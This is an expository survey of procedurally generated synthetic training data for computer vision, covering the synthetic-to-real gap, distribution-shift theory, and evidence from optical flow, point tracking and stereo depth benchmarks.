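# Procedurally generated training data for machine perception: benefits, distribution shift and the limits of realism

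## How a program makes labelled images, and why they differ from real ones

Machine perception is the branch of computing in which a model infers from camera images how far away each surface is, how things are moving, and which objects or people are present. Such models learn from examples that each pair an image with a label, the right answer for that image. For many tasks, the label is harder to obtain than the image. A person can draw a box around a car in a few seconds, but can't look at a photograph and write down the distance in metres at each of its two million pixels.

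A program that builds a three-dimensional scene and renders a picture of it already has the correct labels in memory, so no one has to label the picture by hand. Such pictures are called synthetic data. In procedural generation, the program also creates the scene, by running rules with random parameters instead of loading a room or forest modelled by an artist. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023) introduced Infinigen, a procedural generator of natural landscapes. It contrasts an artist, who shapes a single tree by eye, with a procedural system, which encodes how trees grow and can then produce any number of them. Some models trained only on rendered images immediately work well on real photographs. Others lose a good deal of accuracy, and this loss is called the synthetic-to-real gap.

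### From random numbers to a labelled image

The program draws a list of numbers, z, from a distribution p(z) that its author chose, and builds the scene that z describes. A renderer R computes the image from that scene, x = R(z), and a second function L computes the label from the same scene, y = L(z). The label matches the image because both come from the same z, so no one has to inspect the image to label it.

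For a bare room with one chair, z could hold six numbers: the distance from the camera to the back wall, the distance to the chair, the chair's sideways position, the wall colour, the floor colour and the brightness of the lamp. If the wall is at 4 metres and the chair, a flat panel half a metre wide, is at 2.5 metres, a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels shows the chair 500 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 100 pixels wide. The depth label is 2.5 metres at the chair's pixels and 4 metres where the back wall shows. The chair's outline in the image serves as a segmentation mask, and its corners give a bounding box. Halving the lamp's brightness and running the program again changes nearly every pixel of x but leaves y unchanged, because brightness enters R but not L. With enough examples that vary in brightness, a model learns to make the same predictions under different lighting.

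Real generators need rules about where objects can go. *Infinigen Indoors* (Raistrick, Mei and colleagues, 2024), the indoor successor to Infinigen, lets the user write goals such as "chairs symmetrically around the table" or free space in front of every appliance. A solver then proposes random changes, such as adding, deleting or sliding an object, or regenerating it at another size. It scores how badly the room breaks the goals before the change, l(s), and after it, l(s′), and accepts the change with probability min(exp((l(s) − l(s′))/τ), 1). It always accepts improvements. It accepts a change that worsens the score by 0.1 about two times in three at the starting temperature, τ = 0.25, and practically never at the final one, τ = 0.001. The solver places large furniture first, then medium objects, then small ones.

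A cruder method is to draw a position for an object, check whether it collides with anything, and draw again if it does. *Sceniris* (Shang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop, which usually has a limit on the number of retries. Crowded arrangements reach this limit and fail more often than sparse ones, so the finished scenes do not quite follow the p(z) that the program's author specified.

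The label function needs as much care as the renderer. Earlier datasets often took depth maps from by-products of rendering, which are inaccurate at translucent surfaces, in fog and under motion blur. Raistrick and colleagues wrote separate code for Infinigen that computes depth and surface direction from the geometry. They also avoided bump mapping, a standard graphics technique that shades a flat surface to look rough, because the labels would still describe the surface as flat.

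### A million rooms and one chair

If each of the six numbers in the toy room can take ten values, the program can make a million different images. All of them show the same chair in an empty box under one lamp. A model trained on them gets no examples of a second chair, a rug, a window or a person.

Game designers call this problem the oatmeal problem, after an example from Kate Compton retold in *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016): it is easy to pour 10,000 bowls of oatmeal with the oats in different places, but very hard to make anyone perceive the bowls as different. Compton had human audiences in mind, and a neural network might learn from differences that would bore a player. Still, a counting argument limits how much information those differences can add. *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (Rabii and Cook, 2023) proves a relation between the number of things a generator can produce and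 the Kolmogorov complexity of the most complex one, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the toy case, picking one setting out of a million takes about 20 bits, so no room in the set can contain more than about 20 bits that were not already in the generator's code. Ten times as many settings would add a little over 3 bits. Someone has to write a second chair model, or a rule for how people leave clothes on chairs, before either can appear in the images.

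Parameter counts are therefore a weak measure of variety. Infinigen has 182 generators with 1,070 parameters that a person can interpret, but Raistrick and colleagues warn that this count may overstate its diversity because not all the parameters are independent.

### What the labels are worth

The most obvious benefit is exact labels at every pixel, including depth, surface direction, object outlines, motion between frames, and even the colour of a surface with the lighting removed. A program can also supply labels that no instrument can. Depth sensors such as LiDAR send out light and measure what comes back, but glass lets most of the light through. Researchers have painted glass objects or stuck opaque patches on glass walls to get a reading. In May 2026, *SeeGroup* (2026) still listed the lack of reliable real depth data for transparent objects as a major challenge.

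A generator can label every surface along a line of sight, including those behind glass. Wen, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass*, altered the ray-tracing code of the graphics program Blender to log each surface a ray meets, such as the front of a glass lid, its back and the inside of the pot below. They labelled their real test set of 1,500 photographs by hand, and could mark only which points were nearer and which farther. They then further trained an existing depth model, Metric3D V2, on the rendered images. The share of four-point sets it ordered correctly on the frontmost surfaces in the real photographs rose from 55.14% to 75.20%. The best score among the ten models tested without this training was 70.43%.

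Some training labels can't be collected because the undamaged original no longer exists. Autochromes, an early kind of colour photograph, develop green stains, and usually no clean version of a stained plate survives to serve as the training target. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) describes simulating the bleeding dye on intact plates, which produces damaged and undamaged versions that line up exactly. Simulation also helps with rare conditions. Few parts leave a production line scratched, but a program can put a scratch on every part it renders.

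Once the code exists, labelling an image takes no extra work, but rendering it may take a lot of computing time. Infinigen took 3.5 hours to make one pair of high-resolution stereo images on the machine that Raistrick and colleagues used for timing. At that rate, their training set of 30,000 pairs would take a single such machine about twelve years. Rendered images also avoid privacy problems, because the faces and bedrooms in them belong to nobody, unless the generator was built from scans of real people or homes.

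Other kinds of computer-made images share only some of these properties. Artists can model scenes one at a time, as in Hypersim, an indoor dataset of 461 scenes whose assets cost about $6,000. Researchers can record footage from a commercial game such as Grand Theft Auto V, but the studio has fixed the contents, and much of the surface detail is texture on flat geometry. ProcTHOR, a generator of houses, can arrange an unlimited number of rooms by rule, but it furnishes them from a library of 1,600 ready-made objects.

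Images from generative AI models differ more deeply, because they aren't made from an explicit scene that can supply the labels. Sinha and colleagues class their labels as approximate, because a second model has to recover the outline of a feature such as a scratch from the finished image, and it fails when the scratch is thin and faint. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) also reports structural errors, such as two-headed fish. However, generative models learn texture and sensor noise from real photographs, while a procedural generator reproduces these only as far as somebody has coded them.

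### Distribution shift and the need for coverage

Write p_syn(x, y) for the distribution of image–label pairs that the generator produces and p_real(x, y) for the distribution met in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. With f for the model and ℓ for a loss that scores its answer against the label, the quantity of interest is the average loss on real pairs:

err_real(f) = E_real[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

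Training on renders lowers the corresponding average over synthetic pairs, err_syn(f). The two are easiest to connect when only the images differ and the labelling rule p(y | x) is the same in both worlds, a case that statisticians call covariate shift. Multiplying and dividing by p_syn(x) inside the average then gives

err_real(f) = E_syn[ w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y) ], with w(x) = p_real(x) / p_syn(x)

Suppose 90% of real images show daytime and 10% show night, while a generator makes equal numbers of each. In both sets, a model errs on 4% of day images and 20% of night images, so its error on the synthetic set is 12%. Weighting each image by its category's real share divided by its synthetic share corrects for the generator's proportions. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for day and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for night, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, which is the model's error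 on real images.

If the generator makes no night images, the weight for night is 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. The day images account for 3.6 percentage points of real error, but the night images could add anything from 0 to 10, and rendering more day images doesn't narrow that range. Coverage, meaning whether real-world conditions have any counterpart in the training set, therefore matters more than getting their frequencies right. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, formally require p_syn(x) to stay above some positive ε wherever real images occur. If ε is tiny, the identity still holds, but a few images with enormous weights dominate the estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much of the work on reweighting assumes that the ratio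 has an upper limit or that its exact value is known.

For images, the strict condition almost certainly fails. The more dimensions the data have, the less likely two distributions are to overlap, and a photograph has millions of dimensions. Sensor noise alone may make a photograph impossible for the renderer to produce. In practice, people hope for a looser condition, in which the distributions overlap in the image properties the model uses.

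The assumption that real and generated images share a labelling rule can also fail. A LiDAR sensor pointed at a window may record the distance to the wall behind it, while a renderer records the distance to the pane. A subtler failure occurs when an image fits more than one answer. A toy car close up and a full-sized car far away can produce the same image, so the best guess at distance depends on how often each appears in the generated scenes. Two views of the same car from known positions largely remove this ambiguity, so the estimate depends much less on what those scenes contained.

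### A bound, and why it rarely predicts anything

When reweighting is impossible, theory can still offer a ceiling on the real error. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who proved it for yes-or-no classification. For every model h in a class H, and leaving out a term for finite samples,

err_real(h) ≤ err_syn(h) + ½ d(p_syn, p_real) + λ

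The first term is the error on synthetic images. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on synthetic images and how often they disagree on real ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of synthetic and real error that any single model in H can reach, and h* is the model that reaches it. If λ is large, no model in H has low error on both kinds of image, and training on synthetic images alone cannot be expected to work.

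The proof has three steps. On real images, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate differs between real and synthetic images by at most d/2. On synthetic images, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

This bound is hard to use in practice. Large networks can easily tell renders from photographs. If H is rich enough to contain two models that agree on every render and disagree on every photograph, then d = 2 and the bound allows an error of 100%, so it gives no useful guarantee. Measuring λ requires labels for real images, and renders were used because those labels were missing. It isn't safe to assume that λ is small, either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reproduces an example in which the two domains share a labelling rule and the divergence is small, but λ is large and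 the best classifier trained on synthetic data fails completely on the target.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) tabulated 25 published bounds of this family in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* and found that none of the papers had calculated its whole bound. They then computed four themselves, on handwritten digits and X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four exceeded 100% error until the researchers set aside part of the training data to tune the calculation, after which some became informative. Rendered street scenes are a much harder case than digits. The bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the error.

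Distance between distributions can also be a poor guide to coverage. Johansson and colleagues constructed one case in which a broad training distribution contains the whole target, and another in which the training distribution misses part of it. A common distance measure rates the two distributions as closer in the second case. A generator tuned to make its typical image resemble a typical photograph could therefore score well and still omit night scenes.

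### Looks, contents and four kinds of realism

Researchers who work with simulators usually divide the shift into an appearance gap and a content gap. *Meta-Sim* (2019) treated the two as separate problems, and later work has kept the division. Appearance covers how things look, and *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists colour, material, texture and brightness. Content covers what is in the scene, which *CARLA2Real* (2024) describes as the position, frequency, scale and geometry of objects.

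The two gaps interact. One popular way to reduce the appearance gap is to train a network until its internal features have the same distribution for renders and photographs. But if a quarter of the renders and half of the photographs contain a car, matching the distributions exactly would force some photographs with cars to share features with renders that have none. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) warns of this kind of problem and aligns content first.

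"Realistic" is too coarse a word for a dataset, because a generator can be realistic in one respect and not in others. The rendering can be realistic (light behaves as it should), as can the layout (objects stand where people put them), the object shapes, and the camera (noise, blur, lens and viewpoint match a real device). Wen and colleagues kept the light simulation of the indoor Infinigen but deliberately made its layouts unrealistic: bowls and plates turn up in any room, cabinets stand in the middle of the floor, and some scenes have disco lighting. They wanted clutter in which glass objects overlap. Their jump to 75.20% measures the effect of the whole dataset, so we can't tell from it how much the odd layouts contributed.

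Adding camera flaws to renders can lower accuracy on real photographs, even when the photographs contain the same kinds of flaws. *SynGallery* (2026) trained a system on 24,490 renders to recognise individual paintings from visitors' photographs, which contain compression, sensor noise and motion blur. Every flaw tested lowered accuracy when added to the renders. The flaws also made the renders less similar to the visitors' photographs, as measured by a general-purpose image model. Varying the geometry and light improved accuracy. The test had only 148 real queries, so small differences mean little, but the direction was consistent.

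### Shortcuts

A small difference in appearance between generated and real images can badly hurt a model's performance if it correlates with the label. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) made training images for object detectors by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The pasting left faint seams around the objects, which people would hardly notice, and detectors trained on the images performed poorly. A seam always indicated an object in the training set, but real scenes have no such seams. A cue that predicts the label in training but is absent or unrelated to it in use is called a shortcut. The paper addressed the problem by producing several versions of each scene, changing only the style of blending, so that no one style of edge was tied to the label. This made the images more varied without making any single image more realistic.

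Accuracy on held-out synthetic images cannot reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Johansson and colleagues give a minimal example with two features that each predict the label perfectly in training. In use, one stays perfect and the other is wrong every time, and neither the labelled training data nor the unlabelled target data shows which is which. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) concludes more generally that the problem cannot be solved without assumptions about how training and test conditions are related. The designer of a generator makes those assumptions when choosing what to vary.

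### Realism or variety

A fixed budget has to be divided between realism and variety. An hour of computing can produce one carefully lit image or many rough ones, and a programmer can spend a month on better materials or on more kinds of furniture. Some variety takes very little computing. Shang and colleagues sped up the sampling of layouts at least 234-fold in a test scene made of an apple, a banana and a cabinet, though a million arrangements of those three objects may be too alike to be useful. Producing more images is a separate expense, and the benefit of each additional image shrinks at a rate researchers can measure with learning curves.

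In 2023 the Infinigen team at Princeton suggested that natural scenes alone might be enough to train powerful general models, since human vision evolved among them. A year later Raistrick and colleagues, from the same group, called that hypothesis unproven and judged that data closer to the intended use would probably do better, which is an argument for putting the budget into realistic content. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that instead widen the training distribution so that unfamiliar conditions are more likely to fall inside it. Domain randomization, the most extreme of these, varies the simulator's parameters far beyond anything realistic.

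The theory does not settle whether to spend a fixed budget on realism or variety. Realism may shrink the divergence, and variety may fill in the places where p_syn is zero, but there is no reliable number for either effect. Comparing them requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of the generator, keeps the rest fixed and tests the resulting model on real images. The answer may well be different for matching pixels across two views than for recognising a face.

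## Optical flow and point tracking: learning motion from flying chairs

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next. Each pixel's label is a pair of numbers (u, v), which give how far right and how far down the same bit of surface has moved by the second frame. The usual score is the end-point error, the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions in the second frame. If a pixel moved by (8, 0) and a model predicts (5, 4), the error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Benchmarks report the average over all pixels.

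Nobody can write such labels for real video by hand, and instruments help only in special settings. KITTI, a benchmark filmed from a moving car, gets its labels by combining laser scans with computer models of cars fitted to the traffic. Each of its two editions has only about 200 labelled pairs of frames for training. Many flow researchers therefore also test on Sintel, whose 1,041 labelled pairs come from an open-source animated film. Sintel has a "clean" version and a harder "final" version, which adds effects such as motion blur and fog.

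### Chairs pasted on photographs

FlyingChairs, from 2015, was the training set for FlowNet, the first neural network trained end to end to estimate optical flow. To make the first frame, a program pastes several pictures of chairs onto a Flickr photograph of a city or landscape, each chair at a random place, angle and size. For the second frame, the program applies a separate, smaller random transformation to the background and to each chair.

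All these transformations are affine, so they can shift, rotate, scale or skew a picture but not bend it. A pixel at position p moves to Ap + b, where A is a 2×2 matrix and b is a shift. Its flow is therefore exactly (A − I)p + b, where I is the identity matrix. Each chair also moves with the background, as it would if the camera had moved. Suppose a chair grows by 5% about its centre while the background slides 4 pixels to the left. A pixel 60 pixels to the right of the chair's centre moves 3 pixels right from the growth and 4 left with the background, so its flow label is 1 pixel to the left. The formula holds even where another chair covers the pixel in the second frame.

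In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) give two reasons for choosing chairs. The first is that chairs have thin legs and awkward gaps. The second is that flying chairs are so unlike real scenes that if a network trained on them also worked on other data, it would show that a network can learn to match points from abstract images.

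FlyingThings3D, from the same research group, replaces the flat cut-outs with solid objects, which can turn to show another side or come closer to the camera. The objects are models from ShapeNet, a library of 3D shapes, and they move in straight lines through a background of simple geometric forms. The camera also moves, turning to follow an invisible moving target. Blender renders the scene and computes the flow.

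The two sets are about the same size, at roughly 22,000 examples each. Mayer and colleagues trained the same network on each and tested it on 133 pairs from Sintel's clean version. The chairs gave an error of 5.73 pixels and the 3D scenes 6.64, although one would expect the 3D set to do better. Training on the other 908 Sintel pairs, which come from the same film as the test pairs, also gave a higher error than the chairs, at 6.42 pixels, probably because 908 pairs are too few.

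### What the ablations changed

To find out why chairs worked, Mayer and colleagues built simplified or altered versions of the data, trained a new network on each, and tested it on the full set of labelled Sintel pairs. On this larger test, training on the original chairs gives an error of 4.67, and training on FlyingThings3D gives 5.76. The experiments started from slightly different settings, so the errors below are more comparable within a row than between rows.

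| What changed | Average end-point error on Sintel (clean), in pixels |
|---|---|
| Shapes and motion | Boxes that only slide: 5.29. Sliding polygons and ellipses: 4.86. With rotation and scaling: 4.52. With holes, thin parts and bending as well: 4.50 |
| Texture | Cells of flat colour: 5.85. Colour noise at many scales: 5.08. Photographs: 4.57 |
| Size of the motions | Like Sintel's: 4.60. Doubled: 4.99. Tripled: 5.75 |
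| Lighting on 3D chairs | None: 4.41. Fixed shading: 4.16. Ray-traced lamp: 4.22 |
| Random changes to the images during training | None: 7.66. Colour only: 6.12. Colour and geometry: 4.60 |

Training on rectangles sliding across a photograph already gave better results than training on FlyingThings3D. Adding more kinds of shape and motion helped further, but adding holes to the objects made the results slightly worse, perhaps because few objects in the test data have holes.

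Augmentation, shown in the bottom row of the table, had the largest effect. It means altering each training image at random, for example by changing its brightness or rotating it. Mayer and colleagues estimate that augmentation gives better results with about a hundredth of the data. Without it, the network did much worse, even when it saw a new image pair at every training step. More pairs rendered by the same program would still lack the brightness changes between frames that augmentation introduced.

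The order of training also mattered. After a long run on chairs, further training on chairs brought the error down to 4.15, while switching to FlyingThings3D brought it down to 4.05. Training on a mixture of the two gave an error of 4.25, and training on FlyingThings3D before chairs gave 4.60. Mayer and colleagues suggest that simple images let a network learn what matching is before it is trained on motion in depth. The gain over chairs alone was small in this experiment, but "chairs, then things" became the standard recipe and was still in use in 2026.

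### How far "realism is overrated" holds

Mayer and colleagues concluded that "realism is overrated". For lighting, their evidence is good. Realistic lighting, with proper shadows and moving highlights, did no better than shading fixed to the object's surface, and shading seems to have helped mostly by giving plain surfaces some detail to match. The layout was absurd, and the shapes could be random polygons.

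Other parts of the data were quite realistic, however. The best textures were real photographs, and replacing them with generated patterns added between 0.5 and 1.3 pixels of error, several times the effect of any lighting change. Motion sizes also had to resemble those in the test. They had been tuned to Sintel in FlyingChairs but not in FlyingThings3D, which explains part of FlyingChairs' advantage. It can't explain all of it, because training on FlyingChairs also gave better results for motions of 40 to 160 pixels, which FlyingThings3D covers well.

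The ranking of training sets also depends on the test. Sintel is computer-generated, so most of these numbers measure transfer from one synthetic set to another. Its clean version also lacks the blur that a real camera would add. KITTI was the only test with real images, and the ranking changed there. A small hand-built imitation of KITTI's streets gave an error of 11.09 pixels on KITTI, against 16.23 for chairs and 18.31 for FlyingThings3D. On Sintel, the same street data gave the worst result of any training set, 10.95. Resemblance to the target helped a lot when the target was narrow, but reduced accuracy elsewhere. Adding changes of scale to the abstract shapes also cut the KITTI error, from 18.07 to 15.48, since things grow in the image as a car drives towards them.

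Imitating a particular camera helped as well. Mayer and colleagues tested this on stereo matching, a closely related task, because errors are easier to see in its output. Colour cameras record one colour per pixel and fill in the others from neighbouring pixels, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. Adding these fringes to FlyingThings3D lowered the error on KITTI by 5%. For a low-quality wide-angle camera, adding its blur to the training images produced visibly finer depth maps, though there were no labels to measure the gain. In *SynGallery*, by contrast, every flaw added to the renders of paintings lowered accuracy. The difference may arise because matching depends on fine detail along edges, which a camera's flaws disturb.

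Mayer and colleagues limited their claim to low-level tasks such as flow and warned that it may not hold for object recognition. Stereo researchers retested the claim in 2025. Limiting it to low-level tasks makes sense because flow depends on matching points between frames. Both frames show the same chair, so the images contain the evidence for the right match even if the chair moves unrealistically. A network needs learned knowledge of the world only where that evidence is missing, as on a blank wall or behind another object.

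### Searching for the generator's settings

If the right motions and textures depend on the target, a program could look for them. Sun, Vlasic and colleagues (2021), in *AutoFlow*, built a generator even simpler than FlyingChairs, with random polygons cut from video frames and moved across a flat background. Its settings λ include the range of polygon sizes, the strength of the motion and the amount of blur. For each candidate λ, the system renders a dataset, trains a network θ(λ) on it and measures that network's error Ω on labelled target images. It looks for

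λ* = arg min Ω(θ(λ))

An evolutionary algorithm tries several settings, ranks them by error and samples the next batch from near the better ones. Eight rounds, with eight networks in each, took about a week on 48 graphics processors.

Sun and colleagues then trained a newer network, RAFT, on data generated with the best settings from the search. On Sintel's final version, the error was 2.57 pixels, against 3.76 with chairs and 2.80 with chairs followed by FlyingThings3D. KITTI is the fairer comparison because the search had used Sintel's labels to choose the settings. The advantage was larger there, with an error of 4.23 against 7.63 and 5.92. On clean Sintel, chairs followed by FlyingThings3D still gave a lower error. Sun and colleagues caution that the comparisons aren't strictly fair, since implementations and training settings differed.

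AutoFlow's most quoted result is that training on four of its examples gave a lower error on Sintel's final version than training on 22,872 flying chairs examples (3.57 against 3.76). This result relied heavily on augmentation, which turned the four examples into endless variations. Without random geometric changes, the error with four examples rose to 7.66.

These ablations separate kinds of realism better than the earlier ones did. Replacing random polygons with outlines of real objects brought no gain on Sintel's final version and slightly hurt results on KITTI. Removing motion blur raised the error from 2.75 to 3.77 on Sintel's final version and from 4.66 to 5.68 on KITTI, and removing fog did moderate harm. Neither removal made much difference on clean Sintel. The blur was only a crude filter over each polygon, so training required some form of blur but not an accurate simulation of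 it. Mayer and colleagues could hardly have found this in their flow experiments, because they tested on clean Sintel.

The search produced motions unlike Sintel's, with few small ones and many medium or large ones, which seems to contradict the earlier work. This is probably because the search minimises the average end-point error, a reasonable score but one that gives more weight to fast motion. A RAFT network trained on this data erred by 0.35 pixels on average where the true motion was below 1 pixel, and by 15.08 where it was above 30. One fast pixel therefore adds as much to the average as 43 nearly still ones, so training on small motions does little to lower it.

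Kubric, released a year later, is an open-source generator that scatters 3D objects at random, runs a physics simulation and renders the result by ray tracing. In *Kubric*, Greff, Belletti and colleagues (2022) trained RAFT on its data, with generator settings chosen by hand. The error on KITTI was 4.82, compared with 7.63 after training on chairs and 4.66 after an equivalent run on AutoFlow's polygons. On Sintel, training on Kubric gave the lower error on the clean version, and training on AutoFlow gave the lower error on the final one. Simulating solid objects and their physics therefore helped about as much as choosing good settings for flat shapes. Greff and colleagues had not searched for the best Kubric settings, and they expected that doing so would improve the results.

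### Flow on ordinary video in 2026

For a decade, researchers judged progress in optical flow mostly on Sintel and KITTI. In *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) checked whether that progress carries over to the real world. They collected 8,204 pairs of real frames, some with points marked by hand and some with dense flow reconstructed from high-speed cameras, and tested about 40 models trained on FlyingChairs and then FlyingThings3D. They counted a prediction as wrong if it missed by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true motion.

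Across all the models, those with lower error on the old benchmarks also tended to have lower error on real video. But among the models that beat RAFT on the benchmarks, this relationship vanished or reversed. The large version of SEA-RAFT, a successor to RAFT, cut the share of wrong pixels on KITTI from 17.0% to 12.4%. On the three real collections it did worse than RAFT, with 20.8% wrong against 16.6%, 36.2% against 29.4%, and 46.1% against 33.4%. Because the training recipe was nominally the same, better benchmark scores may partly reflect designs that suit the motions in chairs and Sintel, as Reijalt and colleagues suspect.

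One of their tests used 250 pairs in which nothing moves and only the light changes. Error on this test was among the best predictors of error on the high-speed footage, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The earlier lighting ablation varied the training data rather than the network, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that Sintel was a poor benchmark for measuring the value of realistic lighting. Models that did best on large motions also tended to do worse on these still scenes, as one might expect if everyone optimises an average error dominated by fast-moving pixels.

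Adding more synthetic data has not closed the gap. Some recent models are also trained on TartanAir, a rendered dataset with over a million frame pairs, but Reijalt and colleagues found that this gave no consistent benefit on real video. The most accurate models on their hand-marked pairs were trained on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings alone, or on those plus a small amount of more realistic data.

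*Flow-Anything* (2025) instead starts from real images, generating flow labels for large collections of single photographs. When Reijalt and colleagues reran the model, it got 5.6% of pixels wrong on KITTI, compared with 17.0% for RAFT trained with the standard recipe. The network and the data both differ, so the improvement can't all be credited to the photographs, and KITTI is a narrow test of street scenes. Still, the result is consistent with the large effect of photographic textures found in 2018.

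### Tracking points with falling objects

Optical flow links two neighbouring frames, while point tracking follows a chosen spot, such as the tip of a dog's ear, through a whole video. *TAP-Vid* (2022) set the standard form of the task, in which a model predicts each point's position in every frame and whether the point is hidden. Most of the test videos are real, with tracks that people marked by hand, while the training tracks come from simulation. The main score, Average Jaccard, combines accuracy on position and visibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

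Most trackers start from the same Kubric data, which *TAPTRv3* (2024) describes as 11,000 videos of rigid objects falling to the ground and bouncing, each 24 frames long. *The TIME Machine* (2026) describes a simpler Kubric set in which a program drops a random number of objects, from 3 to 10, and simulates two seconds of physics. Each object gets a random push, a random material (metal or rubber) and one of 11 shapes, including a gear and a teapot, also chosen at random. *Point Prompting* (2025) calls motion in Kubric scenes erratic and unnatural.

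Trackers trained on these scenes still work on people and animals. TAPIR, a tracker trained on Kubric alone, scored 61.3 on DAVIS, a set of real videos. In *BootsTAP*, Doersch, Luc and colleagues (2024) also trained it on 15 million unlabelled real clips from the internet, while continuing to train it on Kubric. One copy of the network, the teacher, tracks points in the original clip, and another, the student, is trained to reproduce those tracks from a version that has been shrunk, shifted and damaged by compression. The teacher's tracks serve as pseudo-labels, which are labels one model produces to train another. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

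Most of the final model's improvement on DAVIS, where it scored 67.4, did not come from real video. In an ablation, a network with the same added capacity and longer training, but only Kubric data, reached 65.0, and adding the real clips raised this to 66.2. About three quarters of the improvement at that stage therefore came from training a larger network for longer on Kubric data. Most of the remaining gain came from correcting a small mistake in the synthetic labels and from relabelling points right at an object's edge so that they follow the object in front. Longer and sharper clips added only 0.3 points. On Kinetics, which has a more varied set of human actions, real video accounted for a larger share of the gain, nearly 2 points out of 5. In a smaller trial, 1% of the real clips did about as well as all of them.

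Doersch and colleagues traced the mistake to a cropping step that had shifted the tracks almost imperceptibly relative to the pixels. After the fix, a tuned TAPIR without real video scored 67.3 on RoboTAP, a set of real robot videos, compared with 65.7 for the version with real video. The relabelled edges and the longer, sharper clips together raised the latter score to 69.2.

The teacher had to stay partly separate from the student. When both copies trained freely to agree with each other, the DAVIS score fell from 65.8 to 49.8. Doersch and colleagues explain that a network can learn to distinguish real clips from synthetic ones and then give trivial answers only on the real clips, where there are no true labels to train against.

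*CoTracker3* (Karaev, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) achieved better results than BootsTAP with a thousandth of the real video. The method takes several trackers trained only on Kubric, has a randomly chosen one label each batch of real videos, and trains a new model on those labels. This student can outdo all its teachers because, as Karaev and colleagues point out, different trackers make different mistakes, which partly cancel, and some are better at hidden points while others stay closer to the starting point. The student also trains on real images. *Real World Point Tracking with Verifier Guided Pseudo Labeling* (Aydemir, 2026) improved the training further by using a learned verifier to choose among the trackers' predictions instead of picking a tracker at random.

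### Better motion instead of better pictures

By late 2026, researchers could compare these approaches on a new test, *RoboTrack* (Shao, Argus and colleagues, 2026), which has 307 real videos of robots and people handling objects, with 2,522 tracks checked by hand. Training on the extra real footage raised the score of CoTracker3, in the version that processes a whole video at once, from 59.8 to 60.2, and that of another tracker, TAPNext, from 55.1 to 60.2. AllTracker, a small model trained on Kubric alone, beat both with 61.4. The best existing tracker scored 63.9 and was also trained on Kubric, but it was built on a large pretrained network.

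Training on real video can also reduce accuracy. On a benchmark of rendered robot videos, the same extra clips lowered TAPNext's score from 75.0 to 65.5. Shao and colleagues suspect this is because internet videos rarely show hands and grippers at close range. If so, the real footage also lacks content that the benchmark tests.

Shao and colleagues next made synthetic robot videos in which a simulated arm picks up objects in houses from ProcTHOR, and the program records the paths of points on their surfaces. The first version did not help. Its labelled points were spread over the whole scene, so most were on walls and floors that never moved. The researchers then kept only points on the arm and the handled objects, and moved those on the arm's fixed base to its moving parts. The motions now closely matched those in the real videos, and the score of a Kubric-trained AllTracker rose from 61.5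 to 63.0.

This experiment isolates the effect of motion better than tripling the displacements did in 2018, because it changed which points had labels and not how the scenes looked. The motions were matched to those in the test itself, which could inflate the result, but the score also rose by 0.6 to 3.0 points on four other benchmarks.

PointOdyssey contains long sequences of moving people and animals, and *Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching* (2025) describes Kubric's images and motion as simpler. Yet adding PointOdyssey to Kubric lowered the average over five benchmarks from 65.6 to 64.0, while adding the robot videos raised it to 67.0. The robot videos helped less without Kubric, with their benefit on robot benchmarks falling from about 1.6 points to 1.0.

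Adding houses beyond the first ten barely helped, with gains on the robot benchmarks of 1.7 points for ten houses, 1.8 for 300 and 1.6 for 1,000. Every house contained the same task, picking something up, and Shao and colleagues expect new tasks and robots to help more than new rooms. They also used one of their trackers to guide a real robot that moved liquid between two vials. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 5 using optical flow. However, they did not run the same trials with the tracker as it was before training on the robot videos, so it is unclear how much those videos contributed.

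Other recent work has focused on the motion and length of training videos. *AllTracker* (2025) found that training on flow and tracking datasets together was crucial to its best results. Objects in a Kubric scene come to rest after a few seconds, which makes long videos useless for training. *TAPNext++* (2026) solves this by giving any object that has slowed down a new random push, and used this method to produce 10,000 videos of 1,024 frames each. *TrackCraft3R* (2026) builds its tracker from a generative video model but still relies mostly on Kubric scenes, which make up about 6,000 of the roughly 6,700 videos in its four synthetic training datasets.

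## Stereo depth: photorealistic rooms with floating objects

Stereo matching estimates depth from two pictures that side-by-side cameras take at the same moment. Software first aligns the pictures so that each point of the scene falls on the same row in both. The point then appears further left in the right-hand picture, and the size of this shift in pixels is its disparity. The distance between the two cameras is the baseline. For a focal length f in pixels, a baseline B and a disparity d, the depth is

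Z = f · B / d

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 10 centimetres, a surface 2 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels, and one 20 metres away has a disparity of 5. A one-pixel error in disparity changes the estimated distance by about 4 centimetres for the near surface and by as much as 5 metres for the far one.

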